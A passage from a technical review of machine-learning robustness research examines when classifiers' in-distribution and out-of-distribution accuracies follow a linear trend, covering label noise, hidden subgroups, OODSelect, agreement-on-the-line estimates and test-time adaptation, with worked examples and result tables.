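| Simulation | 20% | 56–72% | 50–52% | falling |
| Digits | none | 94–95% | 85–88% | rising |
| Digits | 15% | 84–87% | 53–55% | rising |
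| Digits | 20% | 82–86% | 46–49% | falling |
| Digits | 25% | 80–82% | 40–44% | falling |
| Satellite, every label fitted | none | 80–92% | 51–60% | rising |
| Satellite, every label fitted | 50% | 45–75% | 40–46% | falling |
| Satellite, labels not all fitted | 50% | 60–80% | 36–54% | rising, but weaker |

On the digits, wrong labels cause most of the loss in accuracy before the trend reverses. With 15% of labels wrong, OOD accuracy has already fallen by more than 30 points and ID accuracy by about 9, but models with higher ID accuracy still have higher OOD accuracy. Where the trend does reverse, OOD accuracy varies by only a few points and the models do no better than guessing, so a developer would have little reason to use any of them.

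The last two rows of the table show the effect of fitting the wrong labels. The models in the last row were stopped early, regularised more strongly or too narrow to fit every label. Their accuracy on the later images still rises with in-distribution accuracy, and the best of them are more accurate on those images than any model that fitted every wrong label. Sanyal and colleagues suggest that training on wrong labels weakens the trend from the start, and most strongly once the model fits them all.

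When they repeated the satellite experiment with wrong labels but without the link between region and class, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy was almost zero. Label noise and nuisance features were therefore enough to remove the trend on real images, but reversing it also required a spurious feature. A missing trend is also closer than a reversed one to what Miller and colleagues found on Gaussian noise and tissue classification.

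Sanyal and colleagues explain the role of the spurious feature by networks' tendency to learn simple features such as colour first and neglect more complex ones. The network can then use the neglected features as extra nuisance features to fit wrong labels. A simpler explanation is that wrong labels make the sound features less reliable in training, so the network relies more on colour or region. When 20% or more of the digit labels are wrong, accuracy is below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that colour misleads the networks. The experiments don't distinguish between these two explanations.

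### Why more data can make it worse

In the simulation with 20% wrong labels, Sanyal and colleagues found that larger training sets raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy, even though more data usually dilutes the effect of errors. With correct labels, more data improved both. At the 20% error rate, a set of 180 examples has 36 wrong labels and a set of 360 has 72. The classifier learns more about the sound feature from the larger set, which improves ID accuracy, but it also fits more errors, which puts more weight on nuisance features and lowers OOD accuracy. This produces the simulation's falling line of OOD against ID accuracy. Stronger regularisation raised both accuracies, but at every strength the larger noisy sets still gave lower OOD accuracy.

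This result comes only from the simulation, with training sets about as large as the number of features. A linear classifier with 300 weights can't fit thousands of random errors, so with much more data its nuisance weights should shrink again. Deep networks can fit far more errors, so the harm might persist with larger training sets, but Sanyal and colleagues did not vary the amount of data in their image experiments.

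### Are the benchmark labels noisy enough?

The trend reversed at 20% wrong labels on the digits and at 50% on the satellite images. Sanyal and colleagues call label noise common but give no rates for the standard benchmarks. On CIFAR-10, the best model that Recht and colleagues tested agreed with 98.4% of the test labels. No model can predict random errors, so if the training labels are as reliable as the test labels, at most about 1.6% of them are wrong at random. Accuracies on ImageNet are lower, so more of its labels could be wrong, but ImageNet-V2 has one of the clearest trends.

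Training labels also can't explain why CIFAR-10 models follow a line on fog but scatter on Gaussian noise, because the training data are the same in both cases. Gaussian noise also doesn't meet the theorem's second condition, because its average is zero in every pixel, so there is no γ above zero. Wrong labels could still add to the scatter by increasing the weights on nuisance features, which makes a classifier more sensitive to noise of any kind.

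The account fits the tissue images better. A new stain shifts the average patch, which may hurt models that rely on colour. The training set is also so large that even if only 1% of labels were wrong, models would have about 3,000 wrong labels to fit. Early stopping on ID data strengthened the trend considerably, as the account predicts. But early stopping would have the same effect if models came to rely more on colour late in training for a reason other than label errors.

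The number of wrong tissue labels is hard to estimate. ID accuracies near 99% suggest few random errors, but errors in pathologists' outlines are not random. A misplaced outline mislabels a group of neighbouring patches, which usually fall partly in the training set and partly in the ID test set. A model can therefore learn the error in training and be marked correct for repeating it in the ID test. Researchers could measure the effect of label errors directly by leaving out patches near the outlines, or by flipping a further 1%, 5% and 20% of the training labels, and checking each time whether the scatter at the fifth hospital changes.

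### A strong trend from models that always give the same answer

Poor training data can also make a trend look stronger than it is. *Data Curation Matters* describes such a case in tabular data. The task is to predict from census records whether a working adult in the United States earned more than $50,000 in 2018. The researchers turned each record into a sentence and used a language model to convert the sentence into an embedding of 4,096 numbers. They trained classifiers on the embeddings and, with the same settings, on the original table.

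Many of the classifiers trained on embeddings predicted the same class for every person. The researchers call this model collapse, a term more often used for the decline of models trained on machine-generated data. A collapsed model's accuracy equals the share of people who belong to the class it predicts. In the test data, 62.0% of people in California and 89.4% of those in Puerto Rico earned less than $50,000. Every model trained on California data that always predicts the lower income therefore has an ID accuracy of 62.0% and an OOD accuracy of 89.4% in Puerto Rico.

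In one collection of 203 networks, 125 collapsed or nearly collapsed in this way, so their points lay on top of one another. R² was much higher than for the same settings on the original table, although the other 78 points showed no linear trend. To fit well, a line only has to pass near the 125 stacked points and through the middle of the other 78. Suppose the 78 average 15 percentage points higher than the stacked points in ID accuracy and 15 lower in OOD accuracy, and that the two accuracies are unrelated among the 78, each with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. R² is then 0 for the 78 alone and 0.72 for the whole collection, and the fitted line slopes downward, which a developer could mistake for a real trade-off.

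Accuracy hides the problem because the classes are so unequal in size. A well-tuned network on the same kind of embeddings scored 90.1% in Puerto Rico, less than a point above a model that ignores its input. Macro F1, which weights the two classes equally, separates them better, with 57% for the network and 47% for the other model. But it still gives all the collapsed models the same score, so their points stay stacked and still inflate R².

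The study doesn't establish why the models collapse. Seven neural-network settings collapsed with all four language models tested. All seven used the highest learning rate in the search, so unstable training may be partly responsible.

In another collection of 203 networks, tested on Alabama, 37 collapsed on both sources and 52 on only one. Models that collapse only on familiar data form a vertical line in the plot, and those that collapse only on the new source form a horizontal one. Counting each model's predictions per class identifies both kinds without labels.

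## Can a strong average trend hide failures on part of the data?

A strong trend can mislead even when every model works properly. Each accuracy is an average over thousands of examples, so models can improve on most examples and get worse on the rest while their accuracies stay on the trend line. How much the average can hide depends on why the accuracies fall on a line.

### Why averages line up

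Mania and Sra's proof in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* requires two conditions. A weaker model must seldom be right where a stronger one is wrong, and each pattern of right and wrong answers, such as models A and C being right and B wrong, must be about as common in both data sources.

The table shows two collections of three models. In both, models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, and every pattern on which the models differ becomes either 30% more common or 30% less common in the new source.

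| Collection | Models that are right | Share of familiar source | Share of new source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | A, B and C | 60% | 50% |
| Ordered | B and C | 10% | 13% |
| Ordered | C only | 10% | 7% |
| Ordered | none | 20% | 30% |
| Not ordered | A, B and C | 40% | 35% |
| Not ordered | A and C | 20% | 26% |
| Not ordered | B and C | 20% | 14% |
| Not ordered | B only | 10% | 7% |
| Not ordered | none | 10% | 18% |

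The ordered models have OOD accuracies of 50%, 63% and 70%. A line through A and C predicts 60% for B, so B is three points above the line, and no other changes to the patterns of up to 30% could move it further away. Without the ordering, the accuracies are 61%, 56% and 75%. B is then 12 points below the line and less accurate than A, although the patterns changed by the same proportion. Examples that all the models get right, or all get wrong, don't affect the fit because they move every accuracy equally.

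Mania and Sra checked both conditions on 66 ImageNet models. The weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong on less than 9% of the images in every pair, and on less than 5% in 76% of pairs. Patterns became at most 31% rarer or 38% more common from ImageNet to ImageNet-V2, give or take less than one percentage point. For three perfectly ordered models with ID accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%, the theorem then implies that the middle model lies within 5.5 points of the line through the other two.

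The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. On CIFAR-10.1, some rare patterns became more than twice as common. That change is too large for a useful guarantee, yet CIFAR-10.1 shows one of the clearest trends. Mania and Sra don't know why trained models are so similar.

An ImageNet model with higher overall accuracy can still misclassify images that a weaker model gets right. If this happens on 5% of the validation set, it affects 2,500 images. If many pairs of models shared the same exceptions, a researcher could collect those images into a test set on which models with higher overall accuracy do worse.

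### Images on which better models do worse

Kaplun, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Deconstructing Distributions*, built such a test set. They first trained networks many times, stopping regularly to record each network's overall accuracy and its answer on every test image. From these records, they computed each image's accuracy profile, which is the chance that a model with a given overall accuracy gets that image right.

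Images can be sorted into four types. The first two are easy images, which even weak models get right, and hard images, which even strong models get wrong. On "compatible" images, the chance of a right answer closely follows overall accuracy. On "non-monotone" images, that chance falls over some range as overall accuracy rises. For example, one image labelled "Dalmatian" also shows a football. Only the more accurate models recognise the ball, which makes them less likely to answer "Dalmatian".

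Kaplun and colleagues score an image by adding up the drops in its profile. If the chance of a right answer rises from 20% to 70%, falls to 40% and then rises to 90%, the score is 0.3. They call an image non-monotone if its score exceeds 0.1. These images contradict Recht and colleagues' simple model of skill and difficulty, in which a more skilled classifier is more likely to be right on every image.

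Accuracy on a test set is the average of its images' profiles, so it can rise even when some profiles fall. Suppose that for each point of overall accuracy gained, the chance of a right answer falls by one point on 20% of the images and rises by 1.5 points on the other 80%. The average then rises by one point. Even if half the images had falling profiles, the average would rise by a quarter of a point.

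Kaplun and colleagues built their test set, CIFAR-10-Neg, from the test images of CINIC-10, on which the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models otherwise follows a nearly perfect linear trend with their CIFAR-10 accuracy. They kept only images that a CLIP model fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 classified correctly. This helps guard against wrong labels, which would make measured accuracy fall as models improve, because better models choose the true class more often. They then scored the remaining images with several ResNet-18 networks and took the 100 highest-scoring images from each of the ten classes.

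As accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 60% to 80%, accuracy on CIFAR-10-Neg fell by about 20 points. DenseNet-121 networks, which were not used to select the images in CIFAR-10-Neg, showed the same decline. But the best model that Recht and colleagues tested reached 98.4% on CIFAR-10, far above this range, so the result doesn't show whether the strongest models also get worse on CIFAR-10-Neg as they improve on CIFAR-10.

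The pattern reversed for networks pretrained on ImageNet and for CLIP models, which did better on CIFAR-10-Neg as their CIFAR-10 accuracy rose. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because CLIP was used to help choose the CIFAR-10-Neg images. The pretraining data may also have included some of these images, since CINIC-10 takes images from ImageNet.

### When researchers know the subgroups

Images on which models get worse may belong to a recognisable group. For *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues trained 500 models on each of six datasets with two subgroups. In a typical case, the majority subgroup supplied 90% of the training data and half of the shifted test set, so that

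ID accuracy = 0.9 × majority accuracy + 0.1 × minority accuracy

OOD accuracy = 0.5 × majority accuracy + 0.5 × minority accuracy

Suppose a minority subgroup makes up 10% of the ID data and 50% of the OOD data. If accuracy rises from 90% to 94% on the majority but falls from 60% to 57% on the minority, average accuracy still rises from 87.0% to 90.3% on the ID data and from 75.0% to 75.5% on the OOD data.

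Liang and colleagues plotted models' minority accuracy against their majority accuracy and found that the points fell on a narrow curve, which they call a "moon shape". When the training data contained a spurious feature, such as cats appearing mostly indoors and dogs outdoors, part of the curve could slope downward. Along that part, models that did better on the majority consistently did worse on the minority.

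Liang and colleagues tested the cause with birds, cars, horses and planes from CIFAR-10. Models had to tell things that fly from things that stay on land, and the spurious feature was whether the picture showed a vehicle or an animal. Every training set had 6,000 images of vehicles and 4,000 of animals, with the two classes equally common. They changed only how closely the spurious feature matched the class, and a closer match bent the curve more. The moon shape also appeared with IRM and Group DRO, two of the methods that failed to beat ERM on tissue.

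A developer can still predict accuracy on the minority subgroup from a curve this narrow. Liang and colleagues recommend plotting the subgroups separately before choosing a model, which requires knowing each example's subgroup.

### Searching for subsets without subgroup labels

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, use a search called OODSelect to find subsets that nobody has labelled. They train hundreds or thousands of models on the same ID data and record which OOD examples each model gets right. They then give every OOD example j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1, so that

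weighted OOD accuracy of model i = Σⱼ sⱼZᵢⱼ / Σⱼ sⱼ

Here Zᵢⱼ is 1 if model i gets example j right and 0 if it gets it wrong. The search looks for weights that minimise

R + λ(S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

R is the correlation, across models, between ID accuracy and weighted OOD accuracy, both on the probit scale. It runs from −1 to 1, and its square is the R² of a straight-line fit. The second term keeps the total weight close to S, the number of examples the researchers want in the subset. At each step, the program calculates how small changes in the weights would affect the sum of the terms, then adjusts the weights to lower that sum. Most weights end up near 0 or 1, and the examples with weights near 1 form the subset.

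Salaudeen and colleagues count a trend as reversed when R is −0.3 or lower. The last column of the table also requires a rank correlation of −0.3 or lower, which a few extreme models can't produce by themselves.

| Shifted test set | Examples | R on full set | Largest reversed subset, by R | Largest reversed subset, by both measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, new hospital system | 71,433 | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | 55,000 (77%) |
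| CivilComments, new demographic group | 52,823 | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue, "hospital 5" | 146,722 | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | 15,000 (10%) |
| VLCS, photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | 800 (30%) |
| Tissue, "hospital 4" | 129,838 | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | 30,000 (23%) |
| Terra Incognita, new wildlife camera | 6,122 | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | 1,500 (25%) |
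| PACS, sketches instead of other styles | 3,929 | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | 20 (0.5%) |

An R of −0.3 is a weak trend (R² = 0.09), but some of the reversals are much stronger. R is −0.97 on 40,000 of the chest X-rays (56% of the set) and −0.96 on the 25,000 comments.

Salaudeen and colleagues say that their conclusions don't change when they use rank correlation. This holds for most of the datasets but not for PACS or hospital 5. On the 60,000 patches from hospital 5, R is −0.62 but the rank correlation is +0.28, so a few extreme models probably cause the apparent reversal.

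The tissue results also can't be compared directly with those of Miller and colleagues. Both tissue test sets in this table are larger than the data from either hospital that Camelyon17-WILDS keeps out of training, so "hospital 4" and "hospital 5" are apparently not those two hospitals.

### What the size of a subset means

A reversed subset can cover 77% of the data even if better models do worse on far fewer than 77% of the examples. For example, every model might get the same 700 images right in a test set of 1,000. For each point of ID accuracy gained, accuracy might rise by one point on another 200 images and fall by one point on the remaining 100. Accuracy on the full set would then rise by 0.1 points. But the 700 unchanged images and the 100 that get worse would together form a reversed subset covering 80% of the data, on which accuracy falls by 0.125 points.

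If we now remove 120 of the 200 images on which better models do better, each additional point of ID accuracy comes with a drop of only about 0.02 points in accuracy on the remaining 880. R is −1 if the models have no other differences. The subset covers 88% of the test set, but better models do worse on only 100 of its images.

The correlations therefore show that better models do worse on some part of each subset, but they don't show how large that part is or how much accuracy the models lose there. The slope of each reversed line would show the loss, which would be more useful to a developer than the subset's size.

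### Could a search always find such a subset?

The main worry about OODSelect is that searching over so many examples could produce a reversal by chance. Suppose 1,000 models answered 10,000 examples by tossing coins. For about half the examples, correctness would correlate negatively with ID accuracy across the models. These correlations would average only about −0.025, but accuracy on those 5,000 examples combined would correlate with ID accuracy at an R of about −0.87. With a new set of models, R on the same examples would be close to zero.

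Salaudeen and colleagues split their models into three groups, using one to find the subset, another to tune the search and a third to measure the correlations. The reversals appear in the third group, so they can't be accidents of the models used in the search.

Models with similar architectures could still share the same quirks. For the chest X-rays, Salaudeen and colleagues therefore also split the models by family, so that ResNets, for example, appeared in the search or the final test but not both. The negative correlation became weaker but did not disappear. Random subsets of the same size nearly always had a positive correlation, and for the larger subsets it was usually about as strong as on the full set. The search doesn't always find a large subset with a reversed trend, and on PACS it did not.

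These checks don't rule out label errors, which affect every model in the same way. With two classes, a model that classifies 80% of images correctly matches a wrong label 20% of the time, and one that classifies 95% correctly matches it 5% of the time. Better models therefore score lower on mislabelled images, whatever their architecture. In the example with 1,000 images, 100 wrong labels would be enough to produce the reversed subset.

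Salaudeen and colleagues argue against label errors as the explanation by testing the examples that models most often get wrong. On small subsets of these examples, the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy is usually about zero. But this is a weak test for label errors. If nearly every model gets an example wrong, accuracy on it can't vary much with ID accuracy. The test also misses some mislabelled examples, because weaker models predict the wrong label they were given and so are scored as correct. A better test would be to have experts relabel a sample of the often-misclassified examples and a sample of the rest.

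Salaudeen and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which match pictures to written class names, without training them on these datasets. On the selected subsets, their R was between 0.62 and 1.00. If wrong labels caused the reversal, they should also lower the scores of the better vision-language models, so this result suggests that the reversal depends on what models learn from the ID data. However, vision-language models may assign nearly all unfamiliar medical images to the same class, which can inflate R, as it did for the collapsed census models. Salaudeen and colleagues add that the models' training data may have included these public datasets, and they don't treat the result as evidence of robustness.

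### What do the selected images have in common?

The visual pattern is clearest in the wildlife photographs. The selected pictures include bobcats partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the rejected ones look more like the training images, with the animal centred and in daylight. A model that relies on daylight could do well on the rejected pictures and badly on the selected ones.

The chest X-rays come with patient records, so Salaudeen and colleagues could compare the selected subset with the full set. In the subset, 68% of patients had a condition in the category "Pleural Other", which concerns the lining of the lungs, compared with 61% in the full set. The groups also differed in sex, race and the presence of medical devices. The share of X-rays with no finding was almost the same, at 39% and 38%, so the reversal doesn't come from a change in how common the two classes are.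 The differences between the groups are modest, and they don't show which feature causes the models' errors.

For other datasets, Salaudeen and colleagues asked language models to describe the difference. The answers were inconsistent, and one described the VLCS subset as "x-ray or radiographic", although VLCS consists of ordinary photographs. Salaudeen and colleagues gave no description for the tissue patches, which lack detailed records.

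They also found that subsets of different sizes overlapped more than random subsets would, and took this as a sign of coherence. But every search on a dataset starts from the same table of right and wrong answers, so we should expect some overlap even if the images share nothing visible.

### Does a strong trend disqualify a benchmark?

Hidden subsets matter for domain generalisation, the field that develops methods to make models work on new sources. Many of these methods try to stop models from using spurious features, but they seldom beat standard training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM). *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* tested nine baseline methods on seven datasets and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the best published results.

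In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the popular benchmarks contain no change in spurious features large enough to harm OOD accuracy, so a method gains nothing by ignoring those features. They also argue that a benchmark that tests reliance on spurious features should not show a strong positive trend.

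An earlier workshop paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a condition for a good test. The spurious feature's link to the label must reverse or become much weaker in the new source. In the earlier example, the sound feature is right 80% of the time. If the spurious feature's accuracy falls from 90% to 85% in the new source, a model still gains by using it. Using it does harm only when its accuracy is below 80%, and below 50% its link to the label has reversed.

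*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) describes three sources of coloured handwritten digits. Colour predicts the label well in two of them, and the relationship is reversed in the third. Standard methods do well on the first two sources and badly on the third. Adding another source with reversed colours brings the worst accuracy much closer to the typical accuracy. Whether a dataset tests reliance on colour therefore depends on which sources the models train on.

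If a strong positive trend disqualifies a dataset, then ImageNet-V2, the satellite images, VLCS, PACS and Terra Incognita fail. WildTime-arXiv and Waterbirds pass, because Teney and colleagues found falling trends on both. Tissue classification passes with the hospitals and models that Miller and colleagues used, but fails with "hospital 4" in the OODSelect experiments, where R is 0.99.

Passing this criterion doesn't prove that a benchmark tests spurious features. The accuracies of CIFAR-10 models also scatter under Gaussian noise, which could be explained by a change in covariance or by differences in how much the models rely on fine detail, even if no feature's correlation with the label reverses.

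A strong trend doesn't prove the opposite either, unless the models differ in how much they use the spurious feature. Suppose the spurious feature's accuracy in that example falls from 90% to 30%, and every model relies on it for half its predictions. Each model then loses 30 points of accuracy, and since the models differ only in how well they use the sound feature, they lie exactly on a line with slope 1. A new method that ignored the spurious feature would land far above that line, so the benchmark would reward it despite the perfect trend.

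Wenzel and colleagues' results suggest instead that strong trends are common because harmful reversals are rare in practice. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of cows photographed on grass and camels on sand. If cows also stand on grass in most new photographs, a model that relies on grass will usually be right, and a benchmark that gives it a high score will correctly reflect its average performance.

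In their OODSelect paper, Salaudeen and colleagues reply that a feature can help on average and still harm particular groups. They mention historical links between occupation and gender, which may be present in both the training and test data. A model that uses such a link can score well on data from a new source while failing the people who don't fit it. In one version of the paper, they say the positive trend is "often" an artifact of combining unlike examples, but in the conference version they say only that it "can be". Their evidence supports the weaker claim better, because the size of the reversed subsets varies so much between datasets.

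The disagreement is partly about what the benchmark is for. A developer who wants to know the average accuracy at a typical new site can use a benchmark with a strong trend, but one who needs the model to work for unusual patients also needs results for those patients and a test in which the misleading feature's correlation with the label reverses. Benchmarks chosen because they lack a trend can't show how often harmful reversals occur in practice. Measuring that would require a sample of real deployments, chosen before anyone had plotted the models' accuracies.

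## Can a missing trend be detected without labels, or restored?

A developer needs labels to check for an accuracy trend at a new hospital, because the check requires measuring several models' accuracy there. Unlabelled slides are much easier to obtain. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues found that developers can often tell whether the trend holds by comparing several models' predictions on unlabelled data. Kim and colleagues later found that adjusting models to such data can restore a missing trend.

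### Agreement between models

The agreement of two models is the share of examples on which they give the same prediction, right or wrong. Baek and colleagues plotted OOD agreement against ID agreement on probit axes, with one point per pair of models, for several hundred networks, most of them from Miller and colleagues' collection. Where the accuracies followed a line with an R² of at least 0.95, the agreements also followed a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. The agreements were scattered where the R² for accuracy was 0.75 or less.

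| Shifted test set | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.857 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.768 | 0.839 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.946 | 0.972 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.834 | 0.870 |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 0.952 | 0.954 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.738 | 0.424 | 0.700 | 0.411 |
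| Tissue | 0.263 | 0.226 | 0.373 | 0.381 |

A developer who saw only the agreement column would correctly distrust ID accuracy on the last two datasets. Similarly, the agreement and accuracy trends on CIFAR-10 were both weaker with isotropic noise than with covariance-matched noise.

Nobody has fully explained why the agreement line matches the accuracy line. A model's agreement with a perfect classifier is its accuracy, which could explain the match among very good models, but not why pairs of poor models also fall on the line. The match is mostly specific to neural networks. On fog, the agreement line for random forests or nearest-neighbour classifiers did not have the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, proved that in models built on random features, the lines for disagreement and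 error can have different intercepts.

### From agreement to an accuracy estimate

If the two lines coincide, a developer can fit the agreement line without labels and use it to predict accuracy. Suppose models A, B and C have ID accuracies of 85%, 92% and 95%, and agree as follows:

| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID agreement | 84% | 86% | 91% |
| OOD agreement | 65% | 68% | 75% |

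The simpler of two procedures, ALine-S, converts the six agreements to probits and fits a line through the three points:

probit(OOD agreement) = 0.826 × probit(ID agreement) − 0.431

It then puts each model's ID accuracy into the same formula. Model C's ID probit of 1.645 gives an OOD probit of 0.928 and an estimated OOD accuracy of 82.3%. The estimates for A and B are 66.5% and 76.7%.

ALine-S gives any two models with equal ID accuracy the same estimate, even if one of them has failed on the new data. The second procedure, ALine-D, also uses each model's own OOD agreements. Let qⱼ and pⱼ be the probits of model j's ID and OOD accuracy, and let a be the fitted slope. If accuracy and agreement follow one line, subtracting the equation for a pair's agreement from the equation for its average accuracy removes the intercept and leaves

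½(pⱼ + pₖ) = probit(OOD agreement) + a · [½(qⱼ + qₖ) − probit(ID agreement)]

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. Three models give three equations for three unknown accuracies. Larger collections give more equations than unknowns, so the procedure solves them by least squares. In the example, ALine-D estimates 66.6%, 76.3% and 82.6%, almost the same as before.

ALine-S and ALine-D give different estimates for a model that falls off the line. Suppose C's OOD agreement were only 60% with A and 67% with B, while the other models in a larger collection kept the slope and intercept unchanged. ALine-S would still estimate C's OOD accuracy at 82.3%. ALine-D, using the three pairs among A, B and C, would lower its estimate for C to 68.7% and change its estimates for A and B by less than one percentage point.

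### How large are the errors?

Baek and colleagues compared both procedures with methods based on confidence, the probability that a model assigns to its own prediction. One such method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled ID data to choose a threshold such that the share of examples above it equals ID accuracy. It then estimates OOD accuracy as the share of OOD examples above the same threshold. The table lists average errors in percentage points.

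| Shifted test set | ALine-S | ALine-D | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 66.2 |
| Satellite images | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.9 |
| Wildlife cameras | 6.0 | 5.0 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| Tissue | 8.3 | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.3 |

On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement and accuracy lines both have an R² above 0.99, but their slopes differ. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, the agreement line predicts 87.6% OOD accuracy, while the accuracy line gives 83.5%. A strong linear agreement trend is therefore good evidence that the ranking of models will carry over to OOD data, but the predicted accuracies can still be several points too high.

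ALine-D did better than ALine-S on tissue, as one would expect if some models had left the line as C did. Baek and colleagues conclude that ALine-D beats earlier methods even without a trend, although average confidence did slightly better than ALine-D on the wildlife cameras. The conclusion also fails on a different set of networks, for which Kim and colleagues measured an ALine-D error of 13.5 points on tissue, compared with 12.0 from taking two models' agreement as their accuracy. The ALine-D error they measured on Gaussian noise, given earlier, was similarly large. When the trend is weak, then, the agreement plot is useful mainly as a warning, and its estimates are too rough to act on.

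The procedures need at least three models. In Baek and colleagues' tests, fewer than 15 were usually enough where a trend existed, and checkpoints from a single training run could replace separate models. With checkpoints, the error was 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNet-V2.

### Models that are wrong together

Agreement stops tracking accuracy when models make the same mistakes. The earlier example of a stain change that adds a constant to every tumour score is an extreme case. Two models with 95% ID accuracy and independent errors agree on 90.5% of ID patches. If the new stain adds three standard deviations to both models' scores, each labels nearly everything as tumour and accuracy falls to 54%, but agreement rises to 92%. If the stain had pushed the two models in opposite directions, agreement would have collapsed. The low R² for agreement on tissue suggests that real networks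 react differently to the new hospital, which makes the missing trend detectable there.

Shared mistakes are a particular risk with foundation models, because developers often train many small classifiers on the same fixed features. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests this by training only a last layer on top of CLIP. When the last layers started from different random weights, the agreement line matched the accuracy line. When they differed only in the order of the training data, or only in which tenth of the data they were trained on, the agreement line was still straight but lay close to the diagonal, so it predicted almost no loss of accuracy. ALine-D's average error on CIFAR-10-C, relative to the true value, was 15% with different random starting weights, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different subsets.

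A high R² for agreement is therefore little evidence of an accuracy trend if the models are nearly identical. The same experiments found neither an accuracy nor an agreement trend on tissue classification, even with varied starting weights, so using a general-purpose foundation model doesn't by itself restore the trend there.

### Adapting models to the new source

Test-time adaptation changes a trained model using the unlabelled images it is about to classify. Kim and colleagues applied seven such methods to more than 30 architectures:

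- BN_Adapt recomputes the statistics in the batch normalisation layers from the new images.
- TENT and ETA also adjust the scaling parameters of those layers so that the model's predictions become more confident.
- SHOT updates all the layers that compute features.
- ConjPL trains the model on provisional labels of its own making.
- TTT trains it on a task that needs no labels, recognising how far an image has been rotated.
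- SAR adapts vision transformers, which use layer normalisation instead.

On Gaussian noise, TENT raised R² to about 1.0, much as BN_Adapt did in the earlier experiment. On tissue, TENT raised R² from 0.33 to 0.97 for accuracy and from 0.15 to 0.97 for agreement. Accuracy estimates also improved, though not on every dataset.

| Shifted test set | Adaptation | Average OOD accuracy | ALine-D error |
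|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 15 types | none | 68.6% | 5.9 points |
| | BN_Adapt | 83.1% | 0.9 points |
| | TENT | 84.6% | 0.8 points |
| Tissue | none | 65.9% | 13.5 points |
| | TENT | 85.6% | 2.3 points |
| | ETA | 83.6% | 1.4 points |
| ImageNet-C, 15 types | none | 19.6% | 6.0 points |
| | BN_Adapt | 31.0% | 6.1 points |
| | TENT | 43.4% | 4.6 points |
| Wildlife cameras | none | 49.7% | 2.8 points |
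| | TENT | 52.6% | 3.0 points |

The tissue result is the most striking, since adaptation raised accuracy by about 20 points and cut the estimation error to a sixth. The drop in error matters more than the rise in R² because Kim and colleagues' tissue collection includes networks whose feature layers kept their random starting weights. Such models can raise R² by widening the range of accuracies.

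Their explanation is the same as the one given earlier for noise. The shift that remains after adaptation mostly rescales the network's features, and theory predicts a line in that case. On ImageNet-C shot noise, adapted models still lose about 40 points of accuracy but follow a clear line. The line therefore can't always be explained more simply by adaptation removing the accuracy loss, which would put every model near the diagonal.

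Once adaptation restores the trend between ID and OOD accuracy, ID accuracy is a sensible way to choose the adaptation's settings. On tissue, the version of TENT with the best ID accuracy came within 1.4 points of the best OOD accuracy, whether the candidates differed in architecture, learning rate, batch size or number of steps. Choosing the learning rate by how confident the predictions were gave an OOD accuracy 48 points below the best.

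The models in these results kept changing during the test. After each update on a batch of new images, Kim and colleagues tested the updated model on a batch from each source. Both accuracies on the plot are therefore for adapted models, so a developer who deploys the original network cannot rely on the restored line.

### Where adaptation did not restore the trend

Most of the successes depend on batch normalisation. Kim and colleagues suggest that much of a shift is captured in the statistics of these layers, where it is easy to correct, whereas networks without them spread it over all their weights. SAR strengthened the trend in transformers less consistently. T3A, which adapts only the final classifier, reached an R² of 0.80 for accuracy and 0.46 for agreement on Gaussian noise, perhaps because the features passed to the classifier stayed misaligned.

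The gap between those two numbers also weakens the claim that agreement and accuracy trends appear and disappear together. Unadapted networks without normalisation layers have a similar gap on Gaussian noise, where the R² values for accuracy and agreement are 0.29 and 0.71. (Kim and colleagues' table gives the lower value for accuracy, but their text and table are inconsistent about which column is which for another group of networks.) An intermediate R² for agreement is therefore hard to interpret.

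The results of adaptation also depend on its settings. On ImageNet-C, models adapted with very low learning rates departed from the linear trend, and using ID accuracy to choose the learning rate lost 9.7 points. Methods that rely on batch statistics need many images at once, which a clinic that classifies one image at a time doesn't have.

The mix of classes in a batch could also cause problems for adaptation on tissue images. The benchmark's classes are balanced, unlike those on an ordinary slide. Batch statistics from such a slide would differ from the training statistics even if the stain were identical, and adaptation could correct for that difference as if it came from a change of hospital. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with batches drawn from whole slides.

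### Newer estimates without labels

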